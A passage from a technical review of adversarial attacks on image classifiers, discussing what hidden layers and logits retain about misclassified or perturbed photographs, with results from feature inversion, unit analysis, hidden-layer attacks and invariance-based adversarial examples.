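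They judged this by eye, but their one numerical test suggests a difference that people don't notice. They passed reconstructions of 500 photographs back through the classifier and checked whether it gave the same answer as for the original. The robustly trained network did so for 54% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 35% of those it had misclassified. For the standard network, the figures were 49% and 30%. So even good-looking reconstructions lose much of what the classifier relies on, and they lose more when the first answer was wrong. Wrong answers also tend to be less confident, which makes them easier to change. A more useful test would be to ask people, or a different classifier, to name the object in each reconstruction of a misclassified photograph.

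One of the other experiments shows that a reconstruction can contain information the network doesn't use. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but in the robustly trained ResNet-152 it changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. Brightening the original photograph also shifted that network's logits in a regular way. The logits therefore held some information about brightness in a form that couldn't affect the answer.

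Teterwak and colleagues also attacked both versions of ResNet-152 with the one-step output attack, using ε = 0.1. That is about 26/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 13/255 if they run from −1 to 1. The robustly trained network's reconstructions of perturbed photographs looked about as good as its reconstructions of ordinary misclassified ones. The standard network's reconstructions were worse. Its reconstruction of a perturbed fire engine had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine.

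The comparison uses a small number of photographs, all of which both networks misclassified after the attack. The logits may have held more of the fire engine than the reconstruction shows, because the decoder learned from the logits of ordinary photographs and an attack may produce combinations of logits unlike any in its training data. The standard network's decoder also did worse than the robustly trained network's with other unfamiliar logits. Adding random noise to the logits changed its reconstructions much more, and its reconstructions of CIFAR-100 and MNIST images were poorer.

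### What the decoder adds

A natural-looking reconstruction doesn't prove that the layer held everything the picture shows. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, built a decoder that produces natural-looking pictures from any layer. They measured this with the FID score, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike. For AlexNet, the score rose only from 23.6 at the last convolutional layer to 27.4 at the final output. With an older decoder, it rose from 25.2 to 352.6. Both decoders worked from AlexNet, so most of the improvement at the output must come from the newer decoder.

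Their method can also help separate what the layer holds from what the decoder adds. First, an autoencoder compresses the photograph into a code detailed enough to rebuild it. Another network, which can run in either direction, then uses the classifier's activations h to extract from this code a remainder v, containing what the layer has discarded. Training makes v look like random numbers from a normal distribution, whatever h is. To reconstruct a picture, one keeps h, draws a new random v, and runs the process backwards. Repeating this gives many pictures that fit the same activations. Content that stays the same in all of them should come from the layer, since drawing a new v changes only what the layer has discarded.

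Content that stays constant across samples isn't complete proof that the layer encodes it either. If every fire engine in the training photographs is red, the decoder will produce a red one every time from a layer that encodes only "fire engine", even when the original was green. Teterwak and colleagues ran a similar test by changing their decoder's random numbers, which mostly altered shape, pose, size and position. They note that a decoder may miss subtler variation if its discriminator hasn't learned to detect it. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) also compares repeated samples, and reports that networks trained with and without labels differ in sensitivity to adversarial noise.

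For ordinary misclassified photographs, this problem makes the faithful reconstructions more convincing. If a panda were misclassified as a gibbon, a decoder that drew a typical member of the predicted class would draw a gibbon. If the reconstruction still shows a panda, the decoder must have used other information in the logits, such as a high logit for "panda" in second place.

Reconstructions from attacked photographs are harder to interpret. A perturbed photograph of a panda matches its own activations exactly, at every layer and in the logits, so at least one picture that people recognise as a panda always fits perfectly. A photograph of a real gibbon may fit nearly as well, and the prior or decoder then determines which of the two the method produces. A penalty on sharp differences somewhat disfavours the perturbed panda, because the perturbation adds fine noise. Rombach and colleagues'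 decoder excludes adversarial images by design, since it samples only pictures that are likely given its training photographs. If it produced a gibbon from an attacked panda, this would show that natural pictures with such activations tend to be gibbons, but not that the layer had lost the information about the panda.

### How far the activations can move

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) asked how far one can move a layer's activations from their original values and still recover the picture. They define activations h as a representation of a picture x if a readout applied to h returns x, and they used feature inversion as the readout. Under this definition, the same picture can have many representations.

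Researchers took 64 ImageNet photographs, added random Gaussian noise to the activations they produced, and tried to reconstruct the photographs from the noisy activations. In the lower layers of VGG-19, even when noise reduced the activations' correlation with their original values to 0.3, the reconstructions had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the photographs. DINOv2 and CLIP gave similar results in their lower layers.

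The likely reason is redundancy. One of the VGG-19 layers they used, conv3_1, has 802,816 activations for a picture of 150,528 numbers. Most random changes to the activations therefore correspond to no possible change in the picture, so they have little effect on the search for a matching picture. Onoo and colleagues show this with a toy model in which 100 artificial neurons encode a single number.

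They also checked that the image prior alone didn't produce the effect. The prior was an untrained network that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures, and the findings held without it. When they kept the prior but added the noise directly to the pixels, recovery failed at a much smaller distance than in the middle layers of VGG. These checks make their result firmer than judging by eye how good a reconstruction looks.

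A picture's representation size is the largest distance at which it remains recoverable. Onoo and colleagues compared eight photographs that VGG-19 classified correctly with eight whose true class wasn't among its top five answers. The correctly classified photographs had larger representation sizes, especially in the later layers. This suggests that the layers hold misclassified pictures less securely, although the sample is very small. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much fine, irregular texture they contain. Pictures of random noise had a representation size of zero, so photographs with a lot of such texture might have small sizes too, whether or not the network classifies them correctly.

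Gaussian noise is also very different from an output attack because it spreads over all directions and mostly misses the few that the later layers depend on, which the attack targets. An attack could therefore change the answer with a shift in the activations much too small to prevent the picture from being recovered.

### Units that respond to the wrong content

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, examined single units in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They attacked all three networks together, searching for a picture x′ close to the original x that every network would assign to the target class t. The attack minimises

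λ · d(x, x′) + Σᵢ ℓᵢ(x′, t)

where d is the Euclidean distance between the two pictures, ℓᵢ is the loss of network i for the target class, and λ sets how much the distance counts. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, they chose the ten classes with the lowest average probability as targets. This gave 500,000 attacked pictures, and none of the networks classified more than 0.32% of them correctly.

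For every unit, Dong and colleagues collected the 1% of ordinary pictures and the 1% of attacked pictures that activated it most. Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 is a typical example. The ordinary pictures that activated it most showed birds' heads, while the attacked ones showed a variety of objects, most of which the network now classified as birds. Attacked pictures of real birds activated it less. They conclude that such units respond to patches that help to separate the classes, rather than truly detecting objects or parts.

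To measure this over all units, they let pᵢ be the share of a unit's top ordinary pictures that belong to class i, and defined its consistency as

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ cᵢⱼ, with cᵢⱼ = exp(−d²/2)

Here d is the number of steps between classes i and j in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Two kinds of cat two steps apart have a c of 0.14, while a cat and a dog four steps apart have a c of 0.0003. A unit scores 1 if all its top pictures show the same class, and about 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten unrelated classes. Five volunteers judged which of two units represented a higher-level concept more consistently, and their choices matched the measure 84 to 89% of the time.

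Dong and colleagues then compared the classes of each unit's top ordinary pictures with the true classes and the target classes of its top attacked pictures. In all three networks, the more consistent a unit was, the less the true classes matched and the more the target classes did. The units that looked most like object detectors therefore matched the network's wrong answer most closely.

Selecting pictures this way makes the contrast look as sharp as possible. The targets are always very unlikely classes, so an attack on a picture of a bird will rarely aim for another kind of bird. The attack tends to make the bird units less active on that picture, while an attack that gets a van classified as a bird makes them more active on the van. The attacked vans then displace the attacked birds from the top 1%. But the ranking doesn't show how much activation remains on the attacked birds, and a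 probe might still be able to use it.

The attack itself may also contribute. Dong and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible but optimised them against three networks at once, so some of the units may have responded to faint but real features of the target class.

A short paper by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), with the same title, gives exact values for the last convolutional layer. The consistency scores come from an untargeted one-step attack, which has a budget of 1/255 in the paper's accuracy test. The other rows show the share of units that match an object or a texture. They use an iterative attack towards the least likely class and pictures from Broden, a collection in which people have marked objects, parts, textures and other concepts.

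| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average consistency, ordinary pictures | 0.0162 | 0.0296 | 0.0261 |
| Average consistency, attacked pictures | 0.0116 | 0.0187 | 0.0133 |
| Units matching an object, ordinary | 17.2% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Units matching an object, attacked | 10.2% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Units matching a texture, ordinary | 13.3% | 11.9% | 12.7% |
| Units matching a texture, attacked | 12.1% | 2.9% | 4.3% |

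A unit whose top pictures were spread evenly over 34 unrelated classes would have a consistency of 0.0296, and one whose pictures were spread over 53 would have 0.0187. So the average unit in VGG-16 was not very specific even before the attack, and the attack made it less so. The share of units that match an object fell much more steeply, by about four fifths in both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The share that match a texture fell almost as much in these two networks, so the damage isn't limited to the most class-specific units.

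Both papers also describe retraining the networks on attacked pictures, with an extra penalty whenever an attack changed the activations of a chosen layer. In the 2017 experiments, this largely restored the agreement between units and content. The 2019 results are more mixed. In VGG-16, retraining raised the share of units that matched an object on attacked pictures from 6.4% to 17.4%. In ResNet-18, the share rose only from 6.1% to 6.8%, although the number of texture units recovered well.

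### The whole layer moves too

The 2017 paper also measured the whole last convolutional layer, which helps check whether these results could be explained by the attack misleading a few units and leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. It used two ratios. The first, r₁, is the average distance from an attacked picture to real pictures of its true class, divided by the average distance among those real pictures. The second, r₂, is the average distance from the attacked picture to real pictures of the target class, divided by the average distance between the two classes.

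If the attack had changed nothing, both ratios would average about 1. Instead, r₁ averaged 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet-18, and r₂ averaged 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76, in the same order. The layer as a whole had moved away from the true class and towards the target.

These ratios don't show which class is closer, because they have different denominators. Going by the averages for VGG-16, the attacked pictures are closer to the target only if the distance between classes is less than about 1.7 times (1.26 / 0.73) the distance within a class. That seems likely, since two photographs of the same class can differ greatly, but Dong and colleagues don't report how the two distances compare.

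The attacked pictures' activations also differed from those of normal members of the target class. Dong and colleagues modelled each class's activations with a Gaussian distribution and calculated how well each picture fitted the class the network had predicted. In ResNet-18, a randomly chosen attacked picture had a 93% chance of fitting its predicted class worse than a randomly chosen ordinary picture fitted its own. The chance was 85% in VGG-16 and 82% in AlexNet. So the layer usually still held something that didn't belong to the target class, although this test can't show whether it came from the true class.

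One picture suggests that evidence for the true class sometimes still affects a network's output when its answer is wrong. Dong and colleagues looked for the units in a retrained network whose removal most changed its answer. When the network classified an attacked picture of a bulbul as a moving van, these units included one for birds.

### Named concepts in misclassified pictures

Single units can be misleading because one unit may help represent several unrelated things, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these things by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active for any picture. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) reserved some of these features for concepts chosen in advance, such as a beard. They trained each one to predict from the layer's activations whether the concept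 is in the picture and where. The resulting concept score is therefore much like the output of a probe.

Ding and colleagues tracked these scores through ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, on ImageNet and on CelebA, a set of face images that the networks had to classify by gender. They measured the scores' uncertainty using entropy, which is low when the scores are close to 0 or 1 and higher when they are in between. At layer 4 of the transformer, the average entropy on CelebA was 0.222 for correct answers, 0.246 for wrong ones and 0.379 for pictures perturbed with the one-step attack. The differences were much smaller on ImageNet, where the averages in the last layer they measured in ResNet-18 were 0.169, 0.175 and 0.182.

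They write that errors and attacks raise entropy in every layer, but their figures include exceptions. On ImageNet, entropy at the transformer's first measured layer was 0.225 for correct answers, 0.217 for wrong ones and 0.171 for attacked pictures. Entropy also doesn't show which concepts are present. A layer with confident scores for a gibbon's face would have low entropy even if the picture showed a panda.

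Comparing the concept scores before and after an attack is more informative. In ResNet-18, the change generally grew with depth on both datasets and was largest in the last measured layer. In the transformer on ImageNet, it was largest in the first measured layer and smallest in the last. The early layers of a transformer may therefore be more vulnerable to attack than the ResNet results suggest. Large changes in the scores also don't always lead to errors, since the transformer still classified 70% of the attacked CelebA pictures correctly.

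Ding and colleagues then edited the concept scores. Men whom the network had misclassified as women often had low scores for "beard", "moustache" and "Adam's apple". Raising these scores and passing the edited activations to the later layers corrected many of these answers, and lowering them corrected the opposite mistake. In the transformer, the edits worked better in the deeper layers.

The edits show that these concepts influence the network's answer, but not that the layer held the correct content all along, because the researchers chose each edit's direction knowing the true class. The low scores may even have been accurate. A low "beard" score is correct for a man without a beard, and the mistake may then come from the network's reliance on beards.

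### Do the findings conflict?

For attacked pictures, most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different networks. Teterwak and colleagues got faithful reconstructions from a robustly trained network, while Dong and colleagues found misleading units in standard ones. For the same kind of network, their results largely agree. The standard ResNet-152 did not preserve the fire engine, and in the 2017 retrained networks, attacked pictures stayed closer to their true class and the units responded to much the same content as before.

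There is no direct comparison for ordinary misclassified photographs. Dong and colleagues left them out because they considered mistakes like labelling a tabby cat a tiger cat too minor to be interesting.

Both findings can hold in a single layer, such as the logits. Each logit belongs to one class, and when the network is wrong, the largest logit belongs to the wrong class. Yet Teterwak and colleagues recovered much of the original photograph from the 1,000 logits. In Onoo and colleagues' terms, the same activations represent the right picture when the readout is image reconstruction and the wrong class when the readout is the largest logit.

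Something similar could happen in a hidden layer. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 units. Suppose an attack gave 20 of them the values they would have for an unrelated picture, without changing the rest. If all units vary about equally, the correlation between the new and original activations would still be about 0.96, and a reconstructed image would probably change very little. The network's answer could still change if its later layers gave those 20 units enough weight.

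Real attacks clearly change more than 20 units. But the original picture could still be recoverable even after a large shift towards the target class. The ratios r₁ and r₂ compare an attacked picture with other pictures of the two classes, not with its own original. A layer could move towards gibbons in general and still hold the outline of the original panda.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's method can test this, because it can reconstruct an image from a chosen set of units and ignore the others. They used it on a network whose early layers have two separate groups of units, and found that one group held mostly colour and the other mostly edges and brightness. One could do the same with adversarially altered images of pandas in a standard network, reconstructing each image first from the units most specific to pandas and gibbons, and then from all the others. If the layer as a whole preserves the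 picture, the other units should produce a panda from many different random starting points. Restoring only the class-specific units to their values for the unaltered image should then bring back the answer "panda".

The findings would really conflict if a trained decoder reconstructed a panda from the whole layer, but neither a probe nor these simpler inversions could detect one there, even though both worked on the unperturbed photographs. The panda would then probably have come from the decoder. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses reconstruction to identify what a single sparse feature represents from how the picture changes with the feature. Applying this method to the features that an attack alters most could show whether the attack removed the panda's face, added a gibbon's, or did both.

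## Attacks aimed at the hidden layers

An attack on the output may leave the true class readable in the hidden layers only because its objective doesn't reward removing it. Testing whether the network itself preserves that content requires attacking the layers directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) did this in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* by making small changes to one photograph until its activations resembled those of a completely different one.

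### Imitating another photograph

The attack takes a source photograph x_s, say of a car, and a guide photograph x_g, say of a dog. It searches for the picture x that minimises

‖hₖ(x) − hₖ(x_g)‖², subject to ‖x − x_s‖∞ < ε

The objective uses only the activations of layer k, not a class label. Sabour and colleagues mostly let each pixel change by up to 10/255, slightly above the usual limit of 8/255. With changes this small, the picture still looks like the car, and they found no example in which a person could see traces of the guide.

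Most of their tests used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and its layer FC7, the last hidden layer before the logits. Across 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, CaffeNet gave the perturbed picture the guide's class 95 times and never the source's class. Five other networks gave the guide's class 97 to 100% of the time.

To measure how far the activations had moved toward the guide's, the researchers divided the perturbed picture's distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide. A ratio of 1 means the attack made no progress, and 0 means a perfect match.

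| Budget | Second convolutional layer | FC7 | FC7 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10/255 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20/255 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

At 10/255, the attack closes 88% of the gap in FC7 but only 34% in the second convolutional layer, so early layers are hard to overwrite. Fort and Lakshminarayanan, however, made a probe on an early layer fail every time with only 8/255. An attacker needs to shift only a few weighted sums to mislead a linear probe, but has to match every activation in the layer to imitate a guide.

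Sabour and colleagues used Mahendran and Vedaldi's method to reconstruct images from the hidden layers' responses to a few perturbed photographs. When the attack targeted FC7, reconstructions from early layers resembled the source image and those from later layers resembled the guide. When it targeted the third convolutional layer, the reconstruction from that layer was a mixture of the two. An attack can thus replace the source's content with the guide's in a late layer and still leave the source's content recoverable from earlier layers.

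The last column of the table comes from a CaffeNet with random weights. The attack works equally well there, so it can't depend on anything a network learns in training. (With a simpler way of drawing the random weights, the ratio at 10/255 was 0.26.) Sabour and colleagues suspect that the structure of deep networks is partly responsible. The attack was less reliable on low-resolution pictures and handwritten digits, where Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. It may therefore not work as well on the small networks and pictures used in many of the layer-by-layer studies.

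### An ordinary-looking dog

The perturbed car's activations also look typical of a dog. Sabour and colleagues found the three nearest neighbours in FC7 of the perturbed picture and of the guide, excluding the guide itself. The two pictures shared all three neighbours in 71% of 100 pairs, and at least two in 95%. In GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%. They also fitted a Gaussian distribution to some of the guide's neighbours, and the perturbed picture fitted it well compared with the guide's other neighbours.

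These tests add less than they seem to, because any activations that nearly match the guide's will fit a Gaussian centred on the guide well and will usually have the same neighbours. Still, in Dong and colleagues' experiments, pictures altered by output attacks usually fitted their predicted class worse than ordinary pictures did, and the output attacks that Sabour and colleagues tried for comparison also fitted poorly. A detector that looks for unusual activations in FC7 would therefore have much less evidence of an attack aimed at FC7 than of one aimed at the output.

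They also measured the overlap in active units between the perturbed picture and its source, as a share of all units active in either. In the third convolutional layer, the overlap was 85% after an output attack and 60% after a hidden-layer attack. The corresponding figures were 70% and 33% in the fifth convolutional layer, and 39% and 12% in the fully connected layer FC7. So after the output attack, most of the source's active units stayed active until the fully connected layers.

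As in Pócoš and colleagues' experiments, part of this difference may come from when each attack stopped. The output attack looked for the smallest change that would produce the wrong label, while the hidden-layer attack could use its whole budget.

### Disrupting every layer

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, made a fairer comparison by giving every attack the same budget and number of steps. They first tested whether output attacks leave usable content in the deep layers by reconstructing pictures from several layers of VGG-16 and a late module of Inception-v3. The reconstructions of attacked photographs looked very much like those of the originals.

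Their own attack, the Feature Disruptive Attack or FDA, targets all layers together. At each position in a layer, it separates the activations that were above average in the original photograph from those that were below. It then looks for a picture x′ within the budget that maximises

Σₖ ( log ‖low activations in hₖ(x′)‖ − log ‖high activations in hₖ(x′)‖ )

where "low" and "high" refer to the original photograph. This weakens whatever was strongly active and strengthens the rest. The high activations are a rough stand-in for the evidence behind the network's current answer, and the attack needs neither a label nor a guide.

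Ganeshan and colleagues compared FDA with three output attacks, all versions of PGD. The table shows two measures of the damage. The cosine distance compares the attacked image's activations just before the logits with those of the original photograph, and is 0 if they point in the same direction. The rank is the average position of the network's original answer among the 1,000 classes after the attack. The distances are for attacks with a budget of 8/255, and the ranks are for attacks with a budget of 4/255.

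| Aim of the attack | Distance, ResNet-152 | Rank, ResNet-152 | Distance, Inception-v3 | Rank, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the current class | 0.49 | 247 | 0.51 | 525 |
| Raise the strongest rival above it | 0.37 | 22 | 0.41 | 64 |
| Raise the least likely class | 0.60 | 90 | 0.49 | 92 |
| Disrupt every layer (FDA) | 0.81 | 380 | 0.55 | 669 |

The output attacks had already changed the last hidden layer considerably, so any content that survived there was damaged. In Inception-v3, FDA moved that layer only slightly further than the attack on the current class did. The ranks vary just as much between output attacks. An unrelated class would have an average rank of about 500, so a rank of 22 means the original answer remained a strong candidate, while 525 means the logits no longer favoured it. A rank of 669 is further down the ranking than the average for an unrelated class.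 This is also a trace of the original answer, but an ordinary readout would not detect it.

Captions give a better test because they depend on much more than one class. Ganeshan and colleagues used Show-and-Tell, a captioning system built on Inception-v3, and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The system scored 103 on unaltered pictures. Output attacks computed on the original Inception-v3 lowered the score to between 47 and 49, and FDA lowered it to 4.9. White noise scored 2.8.

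Some content may have survived the output attacks because the two systems were poorly matched, since Show-and-Tell had retrained its copy of Inception-v3. When the attackers had full access to the captioning system, an output attack reduced the score from 95 to 32, and FDA reduced it to 4.1. The output attack was therefore more damaging than it first appeared, but the captions still kept some content.

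These experiments suggest fairly clearly that the network does not protect the content. When only the attacker's objective changes, with the same pictures and the same limit on the pixels, the captioning system loses most of the content it could use. So even if the true class survives an attack on the output, it might not survive an attack aimed at the layer. The lost content is unreadable to systems trained on ordinary photographs, but a readout trained on FDA's pictures might still recover some of it.

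### Networks that resist output attacks

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, tested whether networks trained to resist attacks also protect their inner layers. They used seven networks whose published defences were reported to be highly robust to PGD, and trained a classifier much like a linear probe on every residual block. They then ran PGD against one of these inner classifiers instead of the network's output, and gave the resulting picture to the original network.

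Many of these pictures also fooled the network's final classifier, even when the attack had targeted an early block. PGD had failed to find these pictures, although they were within the budget. This suggests that at least some of the defences benefited from gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks less effective without removing the errors they are designed to find. The full LAFEAT attack combines the losses of several inner classifiers, and Yu and colleagues report that it matched the best attack then listed on a public leaderboard for one well-known robustly trained network.

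The same problem affects claims about hidden layers. If a readout still gives the true class after an attack, the layer may be hard to change, or the attack's search may have been too weak to change it.

The way these attacks spread seems to conflict with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that an attack on one layer mainly affects its neighbours. Yu and colleagues also attacked the seventeenth layer of an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet, and the activations differed more and more from the originals in deeper layers, until the network gave wrong answers. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues' inner classifiers pool the activations, while Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes receive every activation separately. Pooling leaves an attacker fewer ways to fool the classifier through details that later layers don't use.

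*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) also found that networks can be robust to changes in the picture while their hidden layers remain highly vulnerable. However, the paper seems to have perturbed the activations directly, and a small change to the picture may not be able to produce the same activations. Training the hidden layers on such perturbations made the whole network more robust.

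Newer attacks can damage a layer's readable content without using any probe. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) studied networks that turn microscope images of tissue into general-purpose activations. The attack perturbs images to make their activations as different as possible from the originals, measured by cosine similarity. This reduced the accuracy of linear probes trained on the activations, although the attack never used those probes. The result makes it less likely that hidden-layer attacks work only by exploiting the weights of one probe. The researchers developed the perturbations using only one network and tested them on seven.

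The choice of layer matters when an attacker wants to fool other networks. In *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), attacks transferred best to other classifiers when they targeted the 14 × 14 feature maps of ResNet-50, which lie in the middle to late part of the network. These attacks were less effective against robustly trained classifiers.

### Different pictures with the same activations

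Relative to the dog photograph, Sabour and colleagues' perturbed car is an error of the opposite kind. The picture has changed completely, while FC7 has hardly changed at all. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a picture x* an invariance-based adversarial example if people would put it in a different class from x, but a chosen layer gives both exactly the same activations:

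hₖ(x*) = hₖ(x), while the true class of x* differs from that of x

The network therefore also gives both pictures the same answer.

To find such pictures, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which can run backwards from its last layer to the exact original picture. The classifier uses only the first 1,000 output values, the logits. They combined the logits of one photograph with the unused values of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the photograph that supplied the unused values, but the network gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the other photograph. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, close to VGG-19's 28.7%. A gradient search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, though the logits matched closely rather than exactly.

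This seems to conflict with Teterwak and colleagues' faithful reconstructions from ResNet-152's logits. But their decoder had learned what photographs usually look like, and the logits may be enough to distinguish one ordinary photograph from others fairly well. A picture of something else could still be constructed to have the same logits.

The invertible network also gives an example of class content that the final answer doesn't use. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small version to tell which of two spheres in 100 dimensions a point lay on, one with radius 1 and one with radius 10. It classified every test point correctly, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained on the last-layer values that the network didn't use for its answer, could still tell the two positions apart.

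They trace the problem to the usual training objective. Let z_s be the logits and z_n the unused values. The total information about the class Y is then

I(Y; x) = I(Y; z_s) + I(Y; z_n | z_s)

Training increases only the information in the logits. If a dog's fur is enough to identify it in the training pictures, training need not make the logits depend on the dog's ears, even if unused values in the last layer represent them well. A picture with misleading fur can then produce a wrong answer while the unused values still contain correct evidence from the ears. Jacobsen and colleagues propose an extra training objective that removes class information from the unused values, which forces it into the logits.

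Making a network robust to small perturbations can make this problem worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested MNIST digit classifiers that resist very large perturbations. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of ε = 0.4 allows a black pixel to rise to 0.4 and a white pixel to fall to 0.6, which is enough to turn some digits into others. When the researchers edited digits by hand within this limit, people changed their answer for 88% of them. When an automated method made the edits, people changed their answer for 37%.

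One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any perturbation within this budget. Yet it agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The guarantee still held, but the alterations had changed which digit the image showed. These results concern only the network's answer, and a budget of 8/255 is unlikely to make a person see a panda as a gibbon. But they do show that a representation can be too stable to reflect a change in the picture's content.

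Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, measured how much of a photograph people can recognise from one layer's activations. They used feature inversion without an image prior and called each resulting picture a model metamer. They accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of pictures match each other.

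People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten vision networks, they recognised fewer and fewer metamers from later layers, and did little better than chance on those from the last layers. Many metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs.

Networks trained on adversarial images produced more recognisable metamers, but networks trained with random perturbations of the same size did not. This is consistent with Teterwak and colleagues' finding that images could be reconstructed better from a robustly trained network. But among 25 such networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant link between how robust a network was and how well people recognised its metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099). So a network's robustness to attacks on its output is a poor guide to how closely a late layer matches what people see.

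If noise can produce the same activations as a panda, and a perturbed car can produce nearly the same activations as a dog, then reading "panda" from a layer's activations is good evidence of a panda only if nobody has optimised the picture to manipulate those activations.

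## How a small change in pixels becomes a wrong class

By changing each pixel by at most about 8/255 of its range, an attacker can give a photograph of a car nearly the same late-layer activations as a photograph of a dog. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this large effect, with different implications for the hidden layers. If many tiny changes add up, a layer may still represent the car even though a later sum goes wrong. If the perturbation contains real evidence for a dog, a layer that responds to it may be representing the picture accurately.

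### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a classifier that has no hidden layers and computes a score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. A perturbation η changes this score by w · η. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, an attacker raises the score most by raising every pixel value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every one with a negative weight by ε. If there are n pixel values and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n, so the same ε has a larger effect when there are more pixels.

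A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.02 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. The aligned perturbation then shifts the score by

3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.02 ≈ 1.93

If the score is the difference between two logits, a shift of 1.93 changes the odds between the two classes by a factor of e^1.93, or about 6.9. A classifier that gave "panda" 80% and "gibbon" 20% would now give "panda" 37%.

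Now suppose the attacker moves every pixel value by the same amount but picks each direction at random. Most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is only

√3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.02 ≈ 0.035

The aligned perturbation is therefore about 55 (√3,072) times as effective as a random one of the same size. For the 150,528 pixel values that ResNet-50 receives, the ratio would be 388. This is why a classifier can work well despite visible random noise and still fail on an invisible perturbation.

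Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The one-step attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This classifier has no hidden layers that could discard information about the digit, and people can still read the perturbed digits. So a classifier can make adversarial errors even when all the evidence reaches its final step.

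Their training experiments also fit the argument. A deeper MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits. Training it on digits with random changes of ±ε only lowered the error rate to 86.2%, while training a network of this kind on perturbed digits lowered it to 17.9%. Random changes almost never line up with the weights, so training on them rarely exposes the network to a harmful one.

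Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the linear explanation to apply, because designers choose layers that behave fairly linearly to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks divide the input space into a huge number of small regions and are exactly linear within each one. The paper reports that a picture and its perturbed copy lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. It concludes that these results falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

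That conclusion seems too strong to me­thodically rule out accumulation, since a line made of many short segments can still be nearly straight.

The number of regions along a path doesn't show how much the network's response bends. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises a more serious objection, that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Accumulation still explains why a small change in pixels is enough to change the class.

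### Growth from layer to layer

In a convolutional network, each unit near the input adds up only a small patch of pixels. A filter in the first layer of ResNet-50 covers 7 × 7 pixels with three colour values each, or 147 numbers. For such a filter, an aligned perturbation is about 12 times as effective as a random one, compared with 388 times for a sum over the whole picture. The rest of the effect has to build up over later layers.

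Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this growth in Inception-v3. For an original picture x and a changed version x′, they computed the relative change in each layer's activations:

Eₖ = ‖hₖ(x′) − hₖ(x)‖ / ‖hₖ(x)‖

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values. The experiment averaged the results over 30 pictures attacked with a budget of 16/255 and compared them with results for pictures that had random noise added. By the top layer, the adversarial perturbation had a much larger effect than the random noise.

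They call this error amplification and noticed it because a defence had failed. They had trained a network, called a denoiser, to restore the original pixels of attacked pictures. For attacks of size 16/255 made using Inception-v3 itself, the denoiser removed about 62% of the average pixel difference, yet Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer until, at the top, it was nearly as large as it would have been without the denoiser.

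Liao and colleagues then trained a denoiser to restore the logits instead of the pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2% against attacks that didn't take the denoiser into account. But the denoised images differed more from the originals in their pixels than the attacked images did, so the direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size.

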